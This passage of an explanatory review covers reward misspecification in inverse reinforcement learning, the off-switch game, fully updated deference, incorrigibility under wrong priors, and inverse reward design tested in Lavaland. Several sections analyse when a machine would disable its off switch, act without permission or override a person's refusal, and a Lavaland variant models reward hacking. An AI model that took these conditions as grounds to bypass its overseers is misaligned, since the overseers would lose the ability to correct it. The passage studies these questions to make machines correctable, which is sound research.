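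|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong λ |

The noisily rational model tolerates the most error about how the person chooses. The machine can identify the best policy even if she doesn't follow the exponential rule, as long as her best actions are also her most frequent ones. If only β is wrong, the machine still ranks every policy correctly, provided that its hypotheses include rewards on every scale, because the error changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. The driver doesn't meet the condition on frequency, because she always takes the road that is worse by her own standards.

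The table also assumes that the machine has the right discount factor and the right transition model (the probabilities of what follows each action). Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to an error in either, even if the inferred reward function only has to give the same optimal policies as the true one. They expected a nearly correct discount factor to still give a nearly correct reward function, but they couldn't test this because, under their definition, two reward functions are either equivalent or not.

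Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions instead of testing whether they are equivalent, and find that the expectation fails in the worst case. To compute the distance, they remove from each reward function the parts that don't affect how it ranks policies, such as potential shaping. They then scale both to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the distance is small, optimising one reward function is guaranteed to lose little reward under the other. If it is large, the loss is large for some policies.

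They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for the transition model. Any reward function with preferences is at a distance of 0.5 from one that is indifferent between all policies, so the guarantee is no better than assuming that the person wants nothing. The only exception for the discount factor is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

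### Why a slightly wrong discount factor matters

The commuter's direct walk is worth 1 and her park route is worth 0. Suppose the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.90, but the right one is 0.89. A shaped reward function adds 900 for entering the park and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.90 these two terms cancel, since 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, so no observation of her walks can be evidence against the shaped version. At 0.89 they leave 900 − 890 = 10, which makes the park route worth 10, more than the direct walk. If the discount factor were wrong by only 0.001, shaping terms ten times larger would have the same effect.

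A machine that also plans with a discount factor of 0.90 would still walk straight to the office. More generally, a noisily rational model that uses the same settings for inference and planning, in the same environment, picks the action the person takes most often. The error does harm when someone corrects the discount factor but keeps the learned reward function, or when the machine uses that function in a different environment. The example also depends on rewards hundreds of times larger than anything the commuter plausibly cares about, and a sensible prior would make such rewards very improbable.

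Transition models cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid in which an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function might give 1 for each outcome, while another gives −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the agent's behavior in this grid can't distinguish them. But if the grid weren't slippery and the agent always moved straight, moving right would earn 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

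A further theorem covers small errors in the observed policy, whatever their cause. Under any continuous behavioural model, including the noisily rational one, two nearly identical policies can come from reward functions with opposite rankings. For example, a driver who prefers the long road by 0.04 points takes it on 51 per cent of trips, and one who prefers the short road by the same margin takes the long road on 49 per cent. The distance between their reward functions is 1, the maximum. But this distance ignores scale, so it would also be 1 if each driver's preference were worth 40 points. If a machine confused the two drivers, either would lose only 0.04 points a trip.

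These theorems assume finitely many states and actions, that all states are reachable, and complete knowledge of the person's policy. They are also worst-case results, so one troublesome pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if almost every other pair is harmless. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of candidate rewards may help. For example, if every candidate rewarded only a single transition, a wrong discount factor wouldn't change the optimal policy. However, the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

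In practice, the discount factor is hard to get right. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people don't discount exponentially, in which case no value of γ is correct.

### When a small modelling error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although their first theorem is as pessimistic as any result in Skalse and Abate. They describe the reward function by a list of numbers, θ, and the machine infers the single θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

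The worst-case theorem applies to environments with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations and any margin, however small, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person whose policy stays within that margin of the assumed model in every state. The demonstrations are the most probable actions under this person's policy, yet the error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction raises the probability of the demonstrated actions within intervals so narrow that the overall divergence from the assumed model hardly changes. It does this only when θ has its true value. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, which seems right, because the person's deviations from the model would have to match a dataset that no one had collected yet.

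Their second theorem excludes such cases. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected reward error ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the divergence at the true θ, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the bound.

With plenty of data, the machine picks the θ at which its model predicts the person best. This θ can predict better than the true one by at most D, because on average no model predicts a person better than her own choice probabilities do. If the true θ is at distance d from the best-fitting one, the curvature means it must predict worse by at least cd²/2. So cd²/2 can't exceed D, which gives the bound.

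Intuitively, the condition requires that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward rises doesn't become attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla. Raising the reward for chocolate will never make that person switch to vanilla. But planning can break the condition. They describe a grid of nine squares where moving up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. This happens because the value of moving up depends on the best plan afterwards, which changes with θ.

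They also bound the divergence D for two common biases, a false belief about how the world works and a wrong discount factor. Both bounds shrink to zero as the bias does, but they can be very loose. For example, with four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound on D is 7.3. By comparison, someone who always takes the same action has a divergence of only 1.4 from a model that chooses randomly among the four.

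The experiments are therefore more informative about how large the reward errors are. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal past lava or stop at a nearer waypoint with a smaller reward. The machine had to infer how much the goal was worth. Some simulated people underestimated the 30 per cent chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others cared too little about later rewards. The reward error rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally, and it was small when the divergence was small. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

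The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer the pad's position from the actions of players who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a policy to imitate them. As the machine's model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell. There was no sign that a small modelling error produced a wildly wrong answer.

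### Whether the two results conflict

A slightly wrong discount factor leaves no useful guarantee in Skalse and Abate's analysis but only a bounded error in Hong and colleagues', mainly because the machine considers different reward functions in each. Skalse and Abate let the reward of every transition vary freely, so the machine can't rule out the commuter's shaped reward. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one θ. Their concavity condition also implies that no two values of θ produce the same policy, because the values between them would then have to make every action more probable at once, which is impossible. This excludes both the pairs of rewards on which the negative theorems depend and the ambiguity that remains even under a correct model.

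So the two sets of theorems are consistent. Skalse and Abate still object to the assumption of a unique best-fitting reward, which is false in most real problems, and to the concavity condition, which Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between rewards. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any ranking, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together. These criticisms of the general claim are fair, but they matter less in the experiments, where the unknown was a single number with a clear meaning, such as the position of a landing pad.

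There are similar results in Bayesian statistics. Hong and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Owhadi and colleagues that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and a 2020 proof by Sprungk that inference is stable if the distance between models is measured differently. There is also some experimental support for the optimistic view. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the models improve.

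The optimistic results seem most relevant when designers already know the form of the reward and need to infer only a few numbers, each of which visibly affects behaviour. A machine that tries to learn what someone wants in general can explain her behaviour wrongly in far more ways, so the negative theorems are more relevant there. They show that a good answer isn't guaranteed, but not that a bad one is likely.

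### Why better predictions may not mean better values

If better human models lead to better rewards, we need a way to tell which models are better. The divergence in Hong and colleagues' bound compares the person's behavior with the model's at her true reward, which nobody knows. In practice, researchers can check only how well a fitted model predicts her actions.

Steinhardt and Evans argued in 2017 that this check can mislead. Machine learning is good at predicting what we observe more accurately, but that accuracy is much weaker evidence that a model has its hidden quantities right. Here those are the person's preferences and beliefs. Very different combinations of the two can fit almost the same actions, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards.

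In the driver example with β = 1, hypothesis B gives ten long trips in a row a probability of only 0.04. Researchers can look for this kind of poor fit in human data. If an engineer notices it and raises β to 5, the probability rises to 0.94, so the model predicts much better. But each long trip now multiplies the odds for B by about 22,000 instead of 6.1, so the machine becomes certain of the wrong reward even faster.

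More varied data would help with some of these problems. In a note on Steinhardt and Evans, Rohin Shah points out that some of their concerns, such as having only short-term data about each person, are practical and would disappear if we knew the person's entire policy. For the driver, that policy would include switching to the short road as soon as she learned it was open. Under hypothesis B, the original model gives a short trip a probability of 0.27, while the "improved" one gives it 0.007.

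## When uncertainty about goals makes a machine accept correction

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the driver example, the machine's expected reward was higher when it could ask the driver about her reward before choosing a road. Assistance games extend this reasoning by treating everything the person does, including reaching for the off switch, as information about the reward. They are the main theoretical basis for the claim that uncertainty about goals makes machines easier to correct.

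*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defines the game as a Markov decision process with two players. The next state and the reward depend on both players' actions, and the reward also depends on a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Both players know the prior from which θ is drawn, but only the person sees the value of θ. At each step, the person acts, the machine updates its posterior over θ and then acts, and both receive the same reward.

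Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator acts as if unobserved, but in an assistance game the person may choose an action because of what it will teach the machine. A driver who cares about the school might take the long road even when she is late, so that her car learns to avoid the short one. The machine has to plan for how its own beliefs will change. This usually makes exact solutions impractical to compute, so much of the theory concerns very small games.

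### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed reward function usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't earn any reward afterwards. In Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies how uncertainty about the reward changes this.

The machine is considering a single action. Its value to the person is U, which she knows and the machine doesn't. The machine has three choices:

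- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. The machine's expected rewards are therefore:

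acting: E[U]

switching off: 0

waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. The same is true of their averages, so waiting is never worse than the other two choices. It is strictly better than both if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The argument requires that the person's decision depend on U and that the machine be uncertain about U. If the switch were triggered at random, waiting would yield some fraction of E[U], which is no more than the machine could get by choosing the better of acting and switching off. A machine that is certain that U is 10 expects 10 from acting and 10 from waiting for a rational person to decide, so it is indifferent. If there is any chance that the person will block the action by mistake, it prefers to act.

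For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person blocks the action whenever it is harmful.

Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields 8(1 − ε) − 4ε, or 8 − 12ε. This is more than 4 only if ε is below 1/3. The limit falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident:

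| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Acting at once | Waiting, if the person never errs | Error rate above which waiting doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

If the machine puts the probability that its action is good at 2/3, it is indifferent between acting and switching itself off, so it gains from consulting anyone who is right more than half the time. At 0.99, it would ignore a person who is right 97 per cent of the time.

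### How much uncertainty to build in

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by applying the softmax rule to the human's choice between allowing an action worth U and blocking it, which is worth 0. With β = 0.1, she allows the good action 73 per cent of the time and the harmful one 12 per cent of the time. In the original example, waiting for her decision then yields 5.4 on average, which is still better than the 4 from acting immediately, even though she blocks more than a quarter of good actions. If the machine is 99 per cent confident that the action is good, acting immediately is better, yielding 9.7 compared with 7.2 for waiting.

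If the machine's belief about U is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that

gain from waiting = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(override)

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, so it is large if her decisions closely follow her interests. An override is a decision that goes against the machine's best guess. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if overrides were random. The machine defers when it is uncertain enough, and the person reliable enough, for the first term to outweigh the second.

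Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure what it is supposed to do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving well, so giving the toddler an off switch would be a bad idea.

In simulations of a product sold to many customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the machine's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but gave customers less value. The value peaked when the machine's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. The loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from, because a very uncertain machine can't tell which one to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a machine that is too certain has less incentive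 to let an irrational person switch it off, and one that is too uncertain is inefficient.

### The cost of obedience

In the off-switch game, a machine that waits for the person's answer has to accept it. If it could hear the answer and then decide for itself, it would sometimes do better by disobeying. Suppose the machine is 99 per cent confident that the action is good, and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. If she says no, Bayes' rule still gives a 92 per cent probability that the action is good, so the machine would conclude that she had probably made a mistake. The action would still have an expected value of 7.5.

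Waiting is useful only if a refusal would change what the machine should do, so it stops being useful at the same error rate at which the machine would start to override a refusal.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and colleagues gave a general proof that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a machine that infers her preferences from her orders can do better for her than one that follows each order literally. For example, it can use her earlier orders to recognise a mistake in the latest one. But they also found that the machine performs worse if it is wrong about how rational she is or which features of the world she cares about. They suggest that the machine should decide when to obey but lean towards obeying.

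### Wrong priors and wrong models of the person

The value lost by obeying is a reason to disobey only if the machine's beliefs are sound. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) challenges the assumption that they are, with scenarios in which a programmer's error in specifying the possible reward functions removes the machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command.

The simplest error is to give the machine a set of possible reward functions that includes none under which the action is harmful. If the person then says no, the machine can only infer that she has made a mistake, no matter how often she refuses.

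Less extreme errors by the machine can also do harm. Suppose the machine is 99 per cent confident that an action is good when the true chance is 50 per cent, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. Her error rate is above the 2 per cent limit, so the machine acts without asking. It calculates an expected value of 9.7 for acting, but the true expected value is −5. Waiting would have had an expected value of 4.25.

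The machine can also misjudge how often the person errs. In the original example, a machine that thinks she errs 40 per cent of the time will act at once and earn 4 on average. If she errs only 1 per cent of the time, waiting would have earned 7.88.

Carey concludes that a shutdown command should depend on weaker assumptions, for instance that engineers have correctly built one small part of the system that they can check. In an assistance game, the command depends on the whole prior and the whole set of reward functions being right.

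### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related problem, which he called fully updated deference. The machine defers because it expects to learn from the person's decision. Once it has learned everything it can from her, it has no reason to defer, even if it is still uncertain about the reward. It will instead take the action that does best on average across the rewards it still considers possible.

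Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that can learn about the reward in other ways might have an incentive to disable its off switch, gather the information elsewhere and decide for itself. For example, a brain scan might reveal whether the person would benefit from the action, with an error rate of 1 per cent. In the original example, a favourable scan raises the probability that the action is good from 0.8 to 0.997. After that, the machine gains from waiting only if the person errs less than about 0.5 per cent of the time.

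The usual reply is that a machine that has learned correctly doesn't need correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that if a machine knows U exactly, it knows what it is supposed to do and should prevent any mistake it expects the person to make. On this view, a machine that stops deferring because it has learned enough is no more worrying than the car that ignores the toddler.

The reply is that people want an off switch mainly in case the machine has learned wrongly. A false assumption led the machine to misjudge the driver who believed the short road was closed. The same assumption led it to assign almost no value to asking her.

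The reply is correct about machines with accurate models, but we can't tell from a machine's confidence whether its model is accurate. The rejoinder therefore seems stronger if the off switch is meant to guard against errors in the model.

A designer may have doubts about the machine that its prior doesn't include. Suppose again that the machine is 99 per cent confident that its action is good, and that the person errs 10 per cent of the time. If that confidence is justified, making the machine wait reduces the expected reward from 9.70 to 8.89, a loss of 0.81. If the action really has only an even chance of being good, waiting raises the expected reward from −5 to 3.5, a gain of 8.5. A designer who thought there was more than about a 9 per cent chance that the machine was overconfident in this way would want it to wait. The machine would also wait if its prior included the same doubt, because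 its overall confidence would then fall to about 95 per cent. Errors that the designer didn't think to include in the prior are harder to deal with.

### When the machine and the person know different things

Deference can fail even if all the machine's beliefs are correct. In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see something the other doesn't. It keeps the other favourable assumptions, including a shared reward, a rational person, a single round and free feedback.

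In one of their examples, a person wants a machine to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine doesn't. The machine has a piece of code and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. She doesn't know which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

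| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person can't tell which type of code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The overall expected reward is 1. In the best pair of strategies, the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, and the person agrees only on version 2.0. This yields (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

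Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. However, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the machine should always ask if she knows only the first digit of the version, but it should run one type of code without asking if she knows the full number.

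This happens because asking also conveys information. If the machine asks only about the riskier code, the person can infer which code it has, and she now knows enough to block the code only on the one version where it would crash. The expected reward rises from 1 to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the machine still asked every time. Limited communication can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which a machine that always asks would almost never ask if it were allowed one extra message.

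In these examples, the person would endorse the machine bypassing her, since they have the same reward and she is better off on average. Bypassing her is more troubling if their rewards are only approximately the same. An observer who saw the machine run code without permission couldn't tell whether it was coordinating well with her or pursuing a mistaken reward.

The main conclusions of the off-switch game also depend on the assumption that the machine incurs no penalty for asking, according to a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that Garber and colleagues cite. At a confidence of 0.99, waiting for a perfect judge is worth only 0.2 more than acting, so any penalty above 0.2 for interrupting her would make the machine act alone.

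### Machines that might not value information

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions whether a machine would always want to learn what the person prefers. He starts with an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once has an expected value of 10, and asking her first has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 and 40.5, so Rob still prefers to ask, but only slightly.

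The preference for asking resembles a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967, that free information never lowers the expected utility of a later decision. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that advanced machines may not meet either condition.

Designers might build a machine that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Such a machine may prefer to avoid information because information could always be misleading. For example, if there were any chance that the person would wrongly say yes, a machine that considered only the worst case in the +10 and −20 example would switch itself off without asking. Risk-averse planning can protect people from a badly specified reward, but it can also weaken the machine's incentive to consult them.

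A real machine can usually only approximate Bayes' rule when it updates. Neth cites his own proof that an agent that gives any positive probability to failing to update correctly should refuse free information in some situations. This rules out a guarantee that such an agent should always accept free information, but it doesn't show that the exceptions are common. A machine that expects to make small updating errors would presumably still ask when the stakes were high and it was very uncertain.

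Even a machine that values information may get an inaccurate answer, for instance by mishearing Alice. In the second hotel example, if Rob confuses yes and no with probability ε, asking yields 40.5 − 41ε, so asking is no longer worthwhile once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. In the first example, where Rob is much less certain, asking is worthwhile until ε reaches 31 per cent.

### Rewarding deference directly

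All these failures arise because the machine defers only when it expects deference to be useful. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes rewarding deference directly instead. Under the definition Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't interfere with its off switch, doesn't try to trigger the switch itself, passes these properties on to any agents it creates, and otherwise does its job.

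Nayebi gives the machine five separate objectives, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The machine maximises a weighted sum of them, but the weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety objectives. Waiting scores +1, while acting without approval or switching itself off scores −1. In a single round, the machine therefore waits regardless of what it believes about U, how often the person errs and what the person and the machine can each see.

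This design avoids the problem of fully updated deference, but it brings back all the disadvantages of obedience. Nayebi also proves that a machine can be corrigible and still do harm on average. To show that the design benefits people, he has to assume that the person always blocks an action whose expected value, given what she knows, is lower than that of switching the machine off.

The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds, when later rewards also count. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor γ. Given the order of the weights, this is possible only if γ is below 1/9, so a reward one step away must count for less than about 11 per cent of an immediate one, a steeper discount than most useful planners apply.

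The theorem also allows for errors in the learned objectives and in planning, but its bound on the probability of failure multiplies these errors by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.1, this factor exceeds a billion after ten rounds. The design might work well outside these limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would.

The 2025 version describes the framework as implementable and suggests how to estimate each objective for a language model, for example by measuring truthfulness with tests of factual accuracy. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models. A machine would have to learn what counts as waiting, honesty or an irreversible effect, and each of these learned objectives could be misspecified, like any other proxy reward.

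### Correcting a machine in one move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the uncertainty about the person's goal but change how the machine interprets her actions. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each will add one of the other two. The person wants either both new blocks at the side (goal A) or one at the side and one on top (goal B).

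Suppose the robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and assumes that she is perfectly rational but chooses as if she were building alone. Under goal A she must place her block at the side, but under goal B she could start with either position, so she is equally likely to choose each. If the robot's prior probability for goal A is b, then after she places a block at the side, its posterior is

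b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is below 1/3, the posterior stays below 1/2, so the robot places its own block on top. If the person places her block on top instead, the robot infers goal B and places its block at the side. Either way they build shape B, so a person who wants shape A can't get it, even though the robot started with only a moderate bias against it.

The robot does better if it assumes that the person anticipates its response. If she wanted goal B, she would place her block on top, because the robot would then know for certain what to do, so if she places it at the side, she must want goal A. The robot can infer her goal from one block, whatever its prior, as long as that prior doesn't rule out either goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this strategy is optimal in any game where each goal has its own signalling actions and the person loses nothing by signalling.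 Their robot is corrigible in the sense that her actions can always redirect it to the goal she wants, though they don't model an off switch.

The proof assumes that both players are perfectly or nearly rational, that they know the same prior, and that the person's goal is on the robot's list. It also assumes that she is signalling. Suppose b is 0.2 and she acts as if she were building alone. The ordinary robot always builds shape B, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. The new robot is right whenever she wants shape A but misreads her half the time when she wants shape B, so it is right only 60 per cent of the time overall.

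## Simulations that treat a written reward as evidence of the intended one

Engineers usually write a reward function for a machine rather than leave it to work out its goal from behaviour alone. They watch what the machine does in some test environments and revise the function until the behaviour looks right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that the machine should treat the written function as evidence of what the engineer wants, much as it would treat a demonstration.

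In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. Her proxy reward favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. She never thinks about lava, so the proxy has no penalty for it. A robot that maximises the proxy as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

Alice checked that the proxy produced good behaviour on her test maps, but those maps had no lava. A reward function with a huge penalty for lava, or one with a bonus for it, would have produced the same behaviour there, so all of these functions remain plausible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot's inference to how we understand the sentence "some of the apples are red". We infer that not all the apples are red, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The robot's inference similarly depends on what Alice would have written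 if she had wanted something else.

### From the proxy to a posterior

Inverse reward design applies the softmax rule to the designer's choice of reward function:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment. The rationality coefficient β now describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. Each reward function is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of grass squares on a route, so the robot needs to infer the true weights.

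The training environment is essential here because it determines which parts of the proxy Alice had reason to get right. Other models of faulty rewards leave it out. For example, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the proxy as independent of the environment given the true reward.

To turn the formula into a probability, the robot must divide by a normalising constant, the total of exp(β × V) over every proxy Alice could have written. These proxies form a continuum, and finding V for each one requires solving a planning problem. As in the driver example, leaving out the constant would distort the comparison between candidates.

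Suppose a training map has a dirt route and a grass route, and half of all proxies lead to each. Under candidate A, the dirt route is worth 2 and the grass route 0. Under candidate B, both are worth 5. Alice's proxy leads to the dirt route, and β = 1. Without the constant, B would look about 20 times more probable than A because it assigns higher rewards to both routes. With the constant, the evidence favours A by a factor of 1.76, because under B Alice would have had no reason to prefer one route. If nine in ten proxies led to the dirt route, the factor would be only 1.09, because even a careless designer would usually have chosen a proxy that leads there.

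Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first estimates the constant from a random sample of proxies. The second sums over possible routes instead of possible proxies, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's proxy, then treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, where β is larger if the robot takes her to be a better designer.

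Neither version teaches the robot that lava is bad. On a map without lava, the true weight on lava doesn't affect V, so the posterior for that weight is no narrower than the prior, as with the commuter's shaped reward. Whether the robot avoids lava depends on how it plans.

### Planning for the worst case needs a reference point

Suppose each square of dirt is worth 0.1 and each square of grass −0.2, while the weight on lava is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. If a robot maximises expected reward, it uses the mean weight on lava, which is 0, so it prefers crossing lava to crossing grass.

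Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot pessimistic. It samples reward weights from the posterior, scores each route by the lowest reward that any sample gives it, and takes the route with the highest score. With enough samples, lava scores close to −1 and the robot goes around it. Less extreme rules include conditional value at risk, which averages over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

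The worst-case rule has a flaw that maximising the average doesn't have. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but moving it can change the robot's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. They subtract the second action's features from both, so that the second action is worth 0 under any weights. With two sampled sets of weights, the rewards might be:

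| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, original features | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Action 2, original features | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Action 1, shifted features | 4 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Action 2, shifted features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shift lowers the rewards of both actions by 1 under the first sample and by 4 under the second. The ranking of the actions under each sample stays the same, and action 1's average reward is still 1.5 points higher. But the worst-case rule switches from action 1 to action 2. After the shift, it selects action 1 only if action 1 has the higher reward under every sample.

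The posterior can't settle where zero should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting the features in the training environment leaves it unchanged. The designer has to choose something to compare each reward with, and they consider three options:

- The starting state. If this is worth 0 under every sample, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- The average features of the behaviour that the proxy produced in training. An uncertain robot then tries to do what it would have done there.
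- The other routes available under the same weights. This allows for some reward functions being generous to every route.

The second option worked best in their trials, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and a familiar kind of route usually existed. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately for each step than for the whole route. For a whole route, a single sample has to assign a low reward to every kind of dangerous square, and a small set of samples may not include such a sample.

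### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid based on Alice's problem. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, apart from the target. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The measure was the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava. There were four versions:

| Version | What the reward depends on | Why a literal robot may enter lava |
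|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate feature for each terrain, including lava | Nothing in training constrained the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, which always agree in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each square, with a different pattern for each terrain | A formula fitted to the other terrains gives lava an arbitrary score |
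| Classifier output | A classifier's judgement of whether a square is dirt, grass or target | The classifier may label lava as the target |

In the first two versions, the robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that followed the proxy literally. In the reward-hacking version, the robot inferred that Alice might have meant either sensor, so it headed for a target that both sensors identified. The results with raw observations were similar, even though no feature represented lava.

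All the robots did much worse when they saw only the classifier's output. With several lava squares on a map, the classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one for the target. The robot's uncertainty about weights then helped little, because the error occurred before the robot applied the reward function. This is worrying for real robots, which often plan using a classifier's output.

The comparison also can't separate the benefit of inferring a posterior from that of planning pessimistically, because the literal robot did neither. A robot that refused to enter unfamiliar terrain might have avoided lava just as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose the planner's settings using the same side-effect and reward-hacking versions they tested it on, which may make those results look better than they should.

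They acknowledge several limits. The robot avoids everything its training left uncertain, so it would also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. The method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square's colour, for instance, probably no weighted sum of them would describe what Alice wants. The model of her mistakes is also simple and doesn't allow for systematic bias.

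### Asking the designer to compare rewards

A robot could find out whether something unfamiliar is gold or lava by asking its designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer answers a series of questions instead of writing a reward once. For each question, the designer is shown a few reward functions and says which works best in the training environment.

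In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Suppose the training environment has three flights:

| Flight | Price | Stops | Overnight | Total cost to Alice, including inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7 | 0 | Yes | $10 |
| B | $8 | 1 | No | $13 |
| C | $6 | 1 | Yes | $14 |

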